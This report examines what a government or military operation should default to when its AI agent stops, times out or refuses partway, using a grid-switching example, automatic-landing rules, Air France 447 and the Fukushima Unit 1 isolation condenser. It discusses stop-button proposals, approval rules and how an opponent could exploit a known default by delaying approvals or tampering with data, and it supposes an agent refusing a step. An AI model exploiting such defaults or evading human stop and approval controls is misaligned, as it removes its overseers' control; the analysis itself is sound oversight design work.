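# What a government or military process should do when its AI pauses, times out or refuses partway

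## Stopping the AI and stopping the operation: the basic terms

A default state is the condition an operation enters when no valid instruction to proceed arrives. Engineers, armed forces and public offices have long had to choose default states for work that can break down or go unanswered partway, such as running a boiler, flying an aircraft or processing a permit application. The same choice arises with AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that plan a task and carry it out with direct access to software tools and controls. An agent can stop with only some steps of a government or military task done. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the work then halts where it is, goes back to where it started, passes to people, or continues within limits.

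In an invented case, a state-owned grid company uses an agent to reroute power around a storm-damaged substation in twelve switching steps. After the sixth, the agent needs a control engineer's approval, which doesn't come. The network is now in a state that was meant to be temporary. The old route is partly disconnected, the new one is incomplete, and one line is carrying the current meant for two. After a while, protective equipment will disconnect that line and a town will lose power. The town had a precarious supply before step one and would have had a good one after step twelve.

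The agent may stop because an answer is missing, because the technology fails, or because the model refuses. In a technical failure, a server may crash, or an uncrewed vehicle may lose its communications connection to its operator, which is called a lost link. In a refusal, the model states that it will not take the next step, where the company expected a command. These triggers differ mainly in what restarts the work. A phone call can supply a missing approval, and a repair can end a crash. A model that refuses may do so again each time someone restarts the agent, because nothing in it is broken, so a person or another system has to take the step instead.

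A user can also lose a working model because of someone else's decision. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company had 90 minutes' notice, according to an Axios headline cited in the paper. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The publicly available one returned worldwide on July 1. To an office whose agent ran on that model, the withdrawal would have looked like a technical failure lasting nearly three weeks.

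Stopping the AI does not have to stop the operation. If the control room has the switching plan and a display of the six completed steps, engineers can do the other six by hand while the agent stays off. The engineers are then the fallback, meaning the people or simpler system that continues the operation when the AI does not. Without a fallback, stopping the AI leaves the network half-switched.

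The opposite mistake is to assume that switching the agent off ends everything it started. Commands it has already queued in other systems may still run. Perez considers this a central difficulty with agents, because many actors share control and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. He also discusses a mathematical proposal for giving a shutdown command priority over every other goal of an AI system. The proposal includes the condition that it works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the move to a safe state. An agent that always obeys the stop button would therefore still leave the grid company with its half-switched network.

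### Safe states and kinds of failure

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez objects that the Act does not settle what counts as a safe state or who may order the halt. This report uses "safe state" to mean a condition in which the operation can stay for a stated time without causing serious harm.

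The definition refers to the operation because the line is still overloaded when the agent is idle. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how engineers use these terms, reports the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's point that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. The definition also includes a stated time because a state may be safe only for a limited period. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2020), writing about car electronics, reads the safe state in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 as functionality that a system maintains after a failure "over a defined time". The half-switched network, for example, may be in a safe state for ten minutes but not for forty.

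When a fail-safe system fails, it moves by itself to a state that its designers chose in advance as safe, usually a stop. The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, which Stolte and colleagues cite, adds that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. An agent that freezes when it loses its approval channel may be fail-safe before step one but hazardous after step six. Some of the engineers in the survey also require the system to stay in the safe state until someone takes a further measure, such as an external reset. This requirement is sensible for the grid, because an agent that resumed by itself when the connection came back could be operating switches based on hour-old information about the network.

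A fail-passive system stops acting without causing a sudden disturbance, and a person must then take over. An example is an autopilot that disengages and leaves the aircraft flying steadily. A fail-operational system can still complete the current phase of the task after a failure. In the grid case, a second, simpler program might continue the switching at least until the network reaches the next arrangement in which it can be left.

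Any contract that uses these terms needs to define them, because their meanings vary. Stolte and colleagues found that some publications use "fail-operational" for a system that keeps running only until it reaches a safe state, while others use it for one that continues to operate normally. They also found "fail-safe" used for a system designed not to fail at all.

"Fail-closed" and "fail-open" are even more confusing, because their meaning depends on the field. In software, a broken or unanswered check either blocks the action (failing closed) or lets it through (failing open). For valves, the words describe the valve's literal position. A closed valve stops the flow, but a closed circuit breaker lets current pass, so a programmer and an electrician in the same control room could hear "it fails closed" and expect opposite things. Blocking is also not always the protective choice. Instrumentation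 Tools' *Safety-critical systems* gives the example of electronic doors in a power cut. Fail-safe doors unlock so that people can get out, while fail-secure doors lock to keep intruders out.

The point of no return is the step after which stopping or reversing is worse than finishing. It may come well before the operation ends. Suppose a repair crew starts work on the damaged substation once step six has disconnected it. Reversing the steps would then put voltage on equipment that people are touching. Automatic landing has published heights, the decision height and the alert height, at which the right response to a problem changes.

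How an operation is stopped can matter as much as when. Perez describes process plants where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in the right order. On a railway, halting one train affects the others on the network. A power grid has some of both problems, because switching has to follow a sequence and an overload on one line can spread to neighbouring lines.

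### What silence means

When nobody responds to a request for approval, a rule written earlier determines whether the system acts. Under hold-for-approval, the system acts only after a person says yes, while under act-unless-vetoed, it acts after a set time unless a person says no.

Both rules appear on a ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. The scale runs from full human control to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. In the wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The two levels work in much the same way when the engineer is at the desk and answers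 promptly, because the engineer sees the proposal and decides. If the engineer does not answer, the town's supply stays on the overloaded line at level five, while at level six the computer moves the seventh switch.

The two rules also have different results when a message gets lost. If the request never reaches the engineer, hold-for-approval stops the work and nobody in the control room knows why. Under act-unless-vetoed, the work goes ahead, and the record shows that the engineer did not object, although the engineer never had the chance. A veto rule therefore needs proof that the notice arrived, such as an acknowledgement from the engineer's screen, before the clock starts.

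*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it puts human control and automation at opposite ends of a single line. The paper argues that a design can have a great deal of both. A plainer gap, for this report, is that the levels describe who may start an action but not the condition of an operation that has stopped after six of its twelve steps. A designer who picks level five because it sounds more cautious has not yet considered that condition.

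Recent designs for AI agents limit how long an agent waits, which adds a choice about what happens when the time runs out. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) routes an approval request that times out to "Terminate or Hold", and the organisation's settings determine which. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three options: ask again, proceed with a safe default, or abort. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) covers actions that wait for a condition to be met, such as a completed security check. When the deadline passes, the software evaluates the situation again and often pauses the action or refers it to someone with more authority. An agent described as holding for approval may therefore hold for only the first few minutes. Neither terminating nor holding changes the position of the six switches.

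### Four questions for every case

Aircraft, reactors and permit offices have little in common as machinery, but the same four questions bring out why each has the default it has:

1. How long can the operation stay halted before the halt itself does serious damage? This is the time to harm.
2. How long does a person need to answer, or to take over?
3. How much harm follows if the system continues and is wrong?
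4. Can anyone reverse the steps already done, and at what cost?

US power grid regulators have set a figure for something close to the time to harm. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Granting Clarification* (2008) describes a reliability rule on how long the network could exceed certain critical operating limits before the risk to the wider system became unacceptable. The rule capped that time at 30 minutes. The commission read the allowance narrowly, accepting a breach only in the limited time after something had gone wrong, while operators were acting to correct it. An agent waiting for a signature would probably not meet that condition.

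A person needs more time than it takes to press a button. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a study of air traffic management, observes that someone who takes over from automation under stress must understand both the situation and how the automation was handling it, which may take longer than doing the job without automation from the start. The engineer who answers the agent's request has to work out why six switches are in their present positions before judging the seventh. If the answer comes late, the network may also have changed since the agent asked. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, handles this by treating a person's approval as new information. The software then checks the action against its rules and the current state again before releasing it.

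Designers of agent software already ask the other two questions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they do if they are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* grades its approval gates similarly: searches run freely, file edits go ahead with a notice to the user, and deleting data or sending money requires an explicit yes. This works well when waiting does little harm, as with most emails and payments. But both schemes grade the next action, and the overloaded line results from the actions before it. A gate that suits step seven on its own can be wrong if the network cannot stay in the state that step six left it in.

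### The example in numbers

A small calculation shows how the four answers combine. All its numbers are invented, and the units of loss are arbitrary.

Suppose that approval times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes. Short waits are then the most common, a few waits are very long, and the time already spent waiting does not help predict how much remains. The "reserve", or time to harm, is how long the line can carry its extra load. If the halt outlasts the reserve, the town loses power and the loss is 100. With a reserve of *r* minutes, the chance that no approval has come by then is e^(−*r*/20), so the expected loss from holding is 100 × e^(−*r*/20). Continuing without approval has a 5% chance of a loss of 1,000, perhaps from a fault that spreads across the region, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Suppose also that an approval that arrives in time removes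 that danger.

With 30 minutes of reserve, holding has an expected loss of about 22 and is better than continuing. With 10 minutes, holding has an expected loss of about 61 and is worse than continuing. The two options are equal at a reserve of roughly 14 minutes. The difference comes from the state of the line, not from the quality of the agent or the engineer.

Suppose the company can undo the six steps at a cost of 15. Reversal is then better than both alternatives at either reserve, and holding would need a reserve of about 38 minutes to match it. The company can do better still by combining defaults, holding at first and acting only if the answer has not come by five minutes before the reserve runs out, which leaves time for the switching.

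| Default | Expected loss, 30 minutes of reserve | Expected loss, 10 minutes of reserve |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hold until approval comes | 22 | 61 |
| Continue at once | 50 | 50 |
| Reverse at once | 15 | 15 |
| Hold, then continue five minutes before the reserve ends | 14 | 39 |
| Hold, then reverse five minutes before the reserve ends | 4 | 12 |

The combined defaults do best because waiting does no harm in this model until the reserve is gone, and most approvals arrive before then. That advantage disappears if the operation passes the point of no return during the wait, for instance because the repair crew has reached the substation. Reversal is then no longer possible at the model's figure of 15, or at any tolerable figure, and someone has to know that before the timer runs out.

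The expected-loss sum doesn't account for the law. If a statute reserves the seventh step for a licensed engineer, continuing without one should not be an option in the table, however low its expected loss. The law can also limit holding, as FERC's reading of the 30-minute allowance suggests.

It also assumes probabilities that a real grid company would not have. With 30 minutes of reserve, continuing has a lower expected loss than holding if the chance of the large loss is below about 2.2%. With 10 minutes, that threshold is about 6.1%. Fifty earlier runs without an accident would not establish which side of these thresholds the agent is on, since a true accident rate of nearly 6% would still produce such a record about one time in twenty. The mean waiting time is also uncertain, because a storm that damages a substation also keeps engineers busy. If the mean wait rises from 20 minutes to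 an hour, the expected loss from holding with 30 minutes of reserve rises from 22 to 61.

The calculation is also valid only if the approval is missing by chance. An opponent who wants to black out the town and knows that the agent holds can delay the engineer's answer until the reserve is gone, which raises the expected loss from 22 to 100. An opponent who knows that the agent continues would do better to tamper with the switching data and then cut the channel, in which case the 5% figure no longer applies. Militaries face this problem with drones, because jamming the link can trigger whatever default the operator has programmed.

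## Automatic landing: handing back control or finishing the landing

An aeroplane on final approach cannot stop while the crew considers a fault. If the autopilot fails, the crew can go around (break off the descent and climb away) or finish the landing, either by hand or with whatever automation still works. After a go-around, the aircraft is safe for as long as its fuel lasts. Aviation regulators have decided in advance which response applies at which height, and for one kind of aircraft the right response reverses in the last few hundred feet.

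### How an automatic landing works

Transmitters on the ground send two radio beams. The localiser beam marks the centre line of the runway, and the glide path marks the slope down to it. Receivers in the aircraft measure how far it has strayed from each beam, and the autopilot steers to correct the error while a linked system adjusts the engines to hold the approach speed. A radio altimeter measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground. Close to the runway, the autopilot lines the nose up with it if there is a crosswind, then raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. On some aircraft, the autopilot also steers along the runway after touchdown until the aircraft is slow enough to taxi.

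The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the required accuracy in its *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022). They define a landing zone that begins 60 metres past the start of the runway and, in the main test, ends at 823 metres. The chance of touching down short of the zone should average no more than one in a million.

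Pilots monitoring an automatic landing have little time to react. At 140 knots on a typical three-degree slope, an aircraft descends about 12 feet a second, so it is about 16 seconds from touchdown at 200 feet and about four seconds at 50 feet, or slightly more once the flare slows the descent.

Category III covers landings in the lowest visibility, where pilots may wait until they are below 100 feet to decide whether to land, or need not decide at all. Older manuals divide the category into IIIa, IIIb and IIIc. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) removed those definitions in 2011, although some of its charts kept the labels for longer. Under the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018), the lowest permitted visibility depends on the aircraft's equipment, the crew's qualifications or the quality of the approach signal, whichever is most restrictive.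 A crew qualified to land when they can see 300 feet along the runway must wait for 600 feet if the aircraft or the signal is only good enough for 600.

### What the autopilot does when it fails

A fail-passive landing system can fail without significantly disturbing the aircraft's path, attitude or trim, but it does not complete the landing. Trim is the balance of the control surfaces, and an aircraft that is out of trim will pitch up or down as soon as the autopilot disengages. The FAA's 1984 circular, *Criteria for Approval of Category III Landing Weather Minima*, added that a single failure should not make the flight controls do anything that the pilot could not readily notice.

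EASA describes two typical fail-passive arrangements. One is a single autopilot with monitors that detect its faults, and the other is a pair of autopilots whose outputs are compared automatically. If the pair disagree, the comparison can't identify which one is wrong, so the pilot has to take over from both.

A fail-operational system can complete the approach, flare and landing with the parts that remain after a failure, but this takes more equipment. One arrangement uses two autopilots with their own monitors, so that the faulty one drops out and the other continues. Another uses three autopilots, because two can still be checked against each other when the third has failed. In both arrangements, the first failure leaves the system without a spare, so it then works as a fail-passive one, and control would pass to the pilot after a second failure.

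Spare autopilots are useless if one cause disables all of them. The 1984 circular therefore required that the redundant systems share no failure modes. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) and the rules that follow it call for special precautions against redundant parts disengaging together.

A hybrid system combines a fail-passive autopilot with a separate source of guidance for the pilot, usually a head-up display, which is a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. If the autopilot fails, the pilot lands by hand using the display. EASA accepts hybrids for decisions below 50 feet, but requires a fully automatic fail-operational system where the pilots make no visual decision. It also requires that a faulty display not lead a pilot to disconnect a working autopilot, since a fallback that draws attention when it isn't needed can cause an accident.

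The permitted failure rates show how much a fail-passive landing depends on the pilot for safety. Below the height at which the pilots commit to landing, EASA allows the system to lose automatic control up to once in a thousand approaches. For a fail-operational system, total loss in the last part of the approach must be "extremely remote". If a fail-passive system failed as often as the rule permits, pilots would have to handle at least 999 of every 1,000 takeovers correctly to keep accidents caused by bad takeovers below one in a million approaches. EASA does not set such a target for pilots. It asks the manufacturer to demonstrate that a crew can land safely by hand after the failure, and can also go around without "exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength". The go-around demonstration typically takes about ten test flights, with simulator trials where necessary.

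### Why the response changes with height

The crew's decisions depend on two heights. By the decision height, the crew must begin a go-around unless they can see enough to judge that the aircraft is well placed to land. The FAA typically allows a decision height no lower than 50 feet for fail-passive systems. The alert height applies to fail-operational systems. If one of the required redundant systems fails above the alert height, the crew breaks off the approach, but if it fails below that height, EASA has the crew ignore the failure and continue. EASA sets the alert height at 100 feet or more and normally no higher than 300 feet. The FAA lets operators choose one at or below 200 feet, usually with a minimum of 50 feet.

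The table applies these rules to two example aircraft. One has a fail-passive system and a decision height of 50 feet, and the other has a fail-operational system, an alert height of 200 feet and no decision height.

| Height at first failure | Fail-passive aircraft | Fail-operational aircraft |
|---:|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | The pilot takes over and goes around, or continues if visibility is good enough for a less demanding kind of approach | The remaining automation keeps flying, and the crew goes around or, under EASA's rules, may change to a higher decision height |
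| 150 feet | The pilot takes over and goes around | The remaining automation lands the aircraft |
| 30 feet | The pilot takes over and goes around, or lands by hand if that is safer | The remaining automation lands the aircraft |

An autopilot that fails at 210 feet may have the same fault as one that fails at 190 feet, but the case for continuing the landing gets stronger as the aircraft descends, because a go-around becomes harder and there is less time for anything else to fail. In a go-around, the aircraft sinks further before it begins to climb, and its engines need time to build up thrust. If it starts from a very low height, it may touch the runway, so EASA requires manufacturers to show that the brakes, spoilers and reverse thrust would not then interfere with the climb.

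Suppose, as an invented example, that the remaining autopilot fails on average once in 1,000 hours of use. The chance that it fails is then about one in 6,000 in the next ten minutes and about one in 225,000 in the last 16 seconds. These figures hold only if the second failure is independent of the first, which is why the rules on common causes matter.

On the four questions, the time to harm is a few seconds, the pilot has little time to understand the fault, the harm expected from continuing is small, and reversing is still possible but becoming riskier. The alert height is thus a point of no return for this type of fault, but not for every type. Both regulators require that a go-around remain safe from any point down to touchdown, because another aircraft may be on the runway or the pilots may lose sight of it. The FAA also does not require operators to write procedures that compel the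 crew to continue after a failure. Its 1984 circular, however, advised that on aircraft where a failure could make a low go-around unsafe, the cockpit indications should not prompt the crew to attempt one below 100 feet.

The two heights also differ in what the pilots' silence means. At the decision height, the crew must go around unless a pilot positively decides to land, which is a form of hold-for-approval. The autopilot does not enforce this rule, so if both pilots did nothing, a working automatic system would keep descending towards the runway. EASA therefore requires equipment that announces the decision height clearly to both pilots, and on aircraft with two pilots an automatic voice also calls it out. A fail-operational landing without a decision height is closer to act-unless-vetoed, since the aircraft lands unless a pilot intervenes.

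If a fail-operational system loses its spare above the alert height, it still works as a fail-passive system, so the crew could in principle continue under the fail-passive rules. EASA permits this if the crew can change to a higher decision height. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999) also listed a system that had "reverted" to fail-passive among the acceptable arrangements, but the FAA's 2018 circular accepts this only if the system reverted before the approach began. If the system degrades during the approach, the crew should go around. The stricter rule prevents some landings that would probably have been safe, but it keeps the crew from having to change the rules of the approach while flying it. Where the FAA still permits a change to a less demanding approach, it wants the crew to complete the change at a safe altitude, for which the 1999 circular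 suggested more than 500 feet.

### Air France 447: a handover to pilots who were not ready

Fail-passive design depends on a person who can take over the moment the automation disconnects. That takeover went wrong on Air France Flight 447, which was lost on June 1, 2009, although the accident happened in cruise and did not involve a landing system. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) published its account in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

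The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators' sequence of events. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that sense airspeed, and for a time the measured airspeeds disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The pilots then made control inputs that destabilised the flight path.

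Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, and before the captain had returned to the cockpit, the aircraft left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. It hit the Atlantic no more than four and a half minutes after leaving cruise at 35,000 feet (AeroSafety World, 2012), and all 216 passengers and 12 crew members died.

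The copilots of Flight 447 had more height than a pilot who takes over during a landing, but they were less prepared. They had 35,000 feet below them, while a pilot who takes over at 50 feet has about four seconds. But a crew landing in fog has planned for the autopilot to fail, is watching for it, and knows which of two manoeuvres to fly. The copilots of Flight 447 had to work out what had happened before they could choose a response, and neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings. Both were qualified airline pilots, but according to AVweb, neither had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with questionable airspeed readings.

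The blocked probes also disabled the automation and, at the same time, corrupted the information the pilots needed to take over. EASA's landing rules address a similar danger by asking manufacturers to consider failures that take away both the automatic system and the pilot's main displays. In such a failure, the pilot and the machine are not independent safeguards, so multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate the risk.

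Keeping the autopilot connected might also have endangered the aircraft, because it would have been acting on false airspeeds. A single accident cannot establish how often pilots fail to take over successfully, but this one is evidence that "a human takes control" is not a sufficient description of a default state. The description also has to include what that person will know, what they have practised and how much time is left.

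### Using the landing rules in a state process

The grid company in the earlier example could likewise change its default by phase. If its agent fails before the repair crew starts work, engineers reverse the steps already done. If it fails later, the fallback continues the switching to the next stable arrangement. The company would write these rules down before the storm and show the current phase on the control-room screen, so that engineers don't lose time finding the right rule after the agent stops.

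Training also has to match the handover. An engineer who can switch lines safely may never have taken over a plan that an agent left half finished. The company would need to rehearse this, including cases where the fault has also corrupted the display of completed steps. The FAA's method of setting visibility limits is useful here too. If the agent is good enough for a task but the night shift has not practised taking over from it, the night shift's ability should limit what the agent may start.

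EASA sensibly does not let manufacturers reduce the calculated probability of failure for Category III landings by arguing that few approaches take place in such poor visibility. Those landings have to be safe enough by themselves. By the same reasoning, a ministry that wanted to use an agent for emergency switching could not rely on the agent's good record with routine maintenance schedules.

Other features of aviation are harder to reproduce. Two pilots can stay ready for the few minutes of an approach, but nobody can watch a procurement or a troop movement with the same attention for six weeks. Such a process would need a rota, with each shift briefing the next on the state of the operation. Landings are also numerous and similar enough for regulators to demand failure rates per thousand or per million. Many state operations happen only once, so someone has to judge where the boundary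 lies between reversing and continuing.

The largest difference is that everyone on a flight deck agrees that the aircraft should land, so a second autopilot can replace the first without discussion, and the crew can ignore a fault below the alert height. If an AI model stops because it judges the next step to be wrong, a second copy will probably refuse too, so it provides no redundancy. A different model might comply, but switching to it would override the first model's objection, and someone with the authority to do that would first have to decide whether the objection was sound. An alert height doesn't help with that decision, and in a fast operation that person may have only seconds to make it.

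## Industrial plants and Fukushima: when the shutdown position is the wrong one

Designers of industrial plants build much of the default response into springs, relays and wiring, whereas a crew landing in fog has to know which response applies at which height. The built-in response is quick and dependable, and it works even without an operator or power. But the hardware can also respond to the wrong event, as it did in a cooling system at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011.

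### How designers build a default into hardware

A trip is an automatic shutdown that starts when a measurement crosses a limit. In a de-energise-to-trip circuit, a current holds the equipment in its running position as long as conditions are normal. The equipment shuts down when the current stops, whether because a sensor has detected danger or because a cable is cut, a fuse blows or a battery dies. If the circuit instead needs power to trip, a dead battery leaves the plant running without protection.

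Perez notes that de-energising is the dominant practice in the process industry, although IEC 61511, the industry's main standard for automatic safety systems, does not require it. Designers have reasons to depart from this practice. For example, if a system puts out fires by flooding a room with gas, a blown fuse should not release the gas on the people inside.

Compressed air often holds a valve in position against a spring. If the air or the control signal fails, the spring moves the valve to its default position. A valve driven by an electric motor usually has no such spring, so it stays where it was.

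| Valve | Movement on loss of power or air | Hazard the designer had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel supply to a furnace | Springs closed | Unburnt fuel collects and explodes |
| Cooling water to a hot vessel | Springs open | The vessel overheats |
| Motor-driven valve on a long pipeline | Stays put | A sudden movement sends a pressure surge down the pipe |

Each of these positions is safe only against the hazard in the last column. If the furnace heats a hospital in winter, closing the fuel valve creates another hazard, which may matter less than an explosion but still needs a plan.

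Software now controls many automatic shutdowns, which exposes them to attack. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### How long the protection has to work

Process safety time is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function doesn't act. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, adds that the safety system should be able to respond fast enough even in worst-case conditions. The term has been in official use in general safety engineering for some time, and the process industry's standard now defines it too, according to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*.

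Only part of that time is available for the response. *Revamps 2025 Issue*, from the refining trade magazine PTQ, separates the time a measurement takes to reach the trip point from the time left for the safety function to act.

Suppose the cooling pump on a chemical reactor fails. The temperature reaches the trip point after four minutes, and the reaction runs out of control after six, so the safety function has two minutes to work. The sensor lags by 15 seconds, the logic takes one second, the feed valve takes 20 seconds to close, and the vessel keeps heating for another 50 seconds. The response therefore takes 86 seconds, which leaves a margin of 34 seconds. An operator who needs five minutes to diagnose the fault is too slow to be the safeguard. A lower trip point would give more time but cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

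Process safety time is measured from a failure while the plant is still operating, and the time to harm is measured from the shutdown. A plant needs both figures, because a shutdown completed within the process safety time may still leave the plant in a condition it can tolerate for only a few hours.

### Stopping in the right order

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop:

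- **Category 0** removes power immediately. A small saw can stop this way, with its blade coasting to rest.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. A heavy rotating drum may need its motor to brake it first.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. A robot arm can then go on holding up its load.

An emergency stop has to use category 0 or 1. The choice needs thought because cutting power to a robot arm could make it drop its load, unless the arm has a mechanical brake.

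Choosing a category is not enough for a chemical plant because, as Perez explains, the running process itself keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. If two chemicals are reacting in a vessel and giving off heat, cutting all the power stops the stirrer and the cooling pump, but the reaction continues. A safer sequence is to stop the feed, keep stirring and cooling until the reaction has died down, lower the pressure, and only then turn off the machinery.

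The sequence also affects who may order the stop. US rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. Even when a court halts a workplace because of imminent danger, the law provides for a halt "in a safe and orderly manner". Someone other than a qualified operator may notice the danger first. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

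### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 before the tsunami

Unit 1 was one of three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi when an earthquake struck off the coast at 14:46 on March 11, 2011. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) describes how sensors detected the ground motion and triggered the automatic insertion of control rods, which stopped the nuclear chain reaction. Up to this point the fail-safe design worked as intended.

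The fuel still produced heat, because the radioactive products of earlier fission go on decaying and nobody can switch that off. A textbook approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives this decay heat as a share of full power:

0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

Here *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor ran before shutdown. For a reactor that has run for a year, the share is about 6.4% after one second, 1.1% after one hour and 0.5% after one day. More detailed calculations give a somewhat higher figure at one hour.

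These small percentages still amount to a lot of heat. Unit 1 was generating 460 megawatts of electricity, which takes roughly 1,400 megawatts of heat. An hour after shutdown, the fuel would still have been producing about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 35 tonnes of water an hour at the reactor's operating pressure.

The earthquake also cut the plant's outside power supply. The reactor protection system lost power as a result, which triggered a signal that closed the main steam valves and separated the reactor from its turbine. Emergency diesel generators started almost at once. With the steam shut in, the pressure rose, and at 14:52 the isolation condenser started automatically.

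An isolation condenser cools a reactor without pumps. Steam rises from the reactor into tubes that pass through a tank of cold water, where it condenses and runs back by gravity. The water in the tank gradually boils off into the open air. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A*, the steam line is normally open and the return line is normally closed, so opening the return valves starts the system. The society and the IAEA both say the tanks need more water after about eight hours, while the plant's emergency procedure was based on about six.

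Unit 1 had two of these loops, A and B. Together they cooled the reactor faster than the permitted 55°C an hour, so at about 15:03 the operators stopped both by closing their return valves. They then controlled the pressure with loop A alone, opening and closing its return valve three times from about 15:17. The main wave of the tsunami arrived between 15:36 and 15:37 and flooded the electrical equipment. Unit 1 lost its alternating current (AC), supplied by the diesel generators, at 15:37 and its direct current (DC), supplied by batteries, by 15:50.

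### How a power failure looked like a broken pipe

In *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a Japanese government inquiry reconstructed what the valves did next. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the plant.

Each condenser loop had four motor-driven valves, two inside the reactor's containment and two outside. Sensors at a bend in the pipe compared the pressure on the outer and inner sides of the curve. If the pipe broke, steam would rush through the bend and the difference would grow. When the pressure ratio passed a set limit, a detection circuit switched off its DC current, a relay dropped out and a second circuit triggered the valve motors to close any open valves.

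A dead battery also stops the current, so when the flood cut the DC supply to the detection circuit, the logic sent the same closing signal it would have sent for a broken pipe. The signal was designed to stay on until the operators pressed a reset button.

The valves did not all respond the same way, because the design combined two defaults. According to the IAEA, a valve would close if its control circuit lost DC power but stay where it was if its motor lost power. Closing took about 20 to 30 seconds, and a valve stopped partway if its motor lost power during that time. The power supplies for the detection circuit, the closing circuit and the motors were in different parts of the buildings, so the water probably did not reach them all at once. The valves' final positions depended on the order in which these supplies flooded, which no designer had chosen.

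Investigators could establish some of those positions but not all:

| Valves | Location and motor supply | Before the power failed | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A and 4A | Inside containment, AC | Open | Partly open, by an unknown amount |
| 2A | Outside, DC | Open | Open, after the crew had reopened it |
| 3A, return valve | Outside, DC | Probably closed by the crew | Open, after the crew had reopened it |
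| 1B and 4B | Inside containment, AC | Open | Partly open, by an unknown amount |
| 2B | Outside, DC | Open | Closed |
| 3B, return valve | Outside, DC | Closed by the crew | Closed |

The best evidence that the closing signal went out is valve 2B, which TEPCO found fully closed although it had been open and no operator had closed it. The evidence for loop A is less direct. The trade journal Modern Power Systems, citing TEPCO's study, reports that when instruments worked again on March 24, the water returning from loop A was at about 140°C, compared with 38°C in loop B. Some steam must therefore have been getting through valves 1A and 4A. But loop A's tank was still about 65% full in October, against a normal level of about 80%, and nobody had refilled it. The Japanese inquiry concluded that the loop could not have cooled the reactor effectively after the tsunami.

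The Science Council of Japan (2017) similarly estimated that the valves were "almost completely closed" and that the condenser did not work from then on. However, the IAEA says that later investigations had not confirmed the positions of the inner valves. Nuclear Engineering International reports that TEPCO thought an accumulation of hydrogen could also have contributed to the failure. Damaged fuel could have released hydrogen that blocked the condenser tubes.

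The position of valve 3A complicates the usual account, in which the fail-safe closure alone cut off the cooling. The reactor's pressure had stopped falling and begun to rise just before the power failed, which suggests that the crew had closed 3A as part of its normal cycling. The IAEA therefore dates the loss of core cooling to that routine stop. The operators would have reopened the valve within minutes, but the flood left them no way to do so, and a short pause in cooling became a lasting loss. The closing signal also shut or nearly shut the other three valves. If those had stayed open, the crew would have needed to reopen only 3A, which was outside the containment.

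### Nearly three hours before anyone noticed

The flood also darkened the control panel, so the crew could not see the valve positions or, at first, the water level. As on Air France Flight 447, one cause had disabled the automatic system and removed the information people needed to take over from it. The crew's emergency procedures assumed working instruments and did not cover the loss of all AC and DC power.

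None of the operators on duty had run the condenser before the earthquake. They could not remember whether valve 3A was open when the power failed, and none of them realised that the other valves would close by themselves. A working condenser blows steam noisily from two vents in the wall of the reactor building, so they could also have checked by sending someone to look, but no one went in the first hours.

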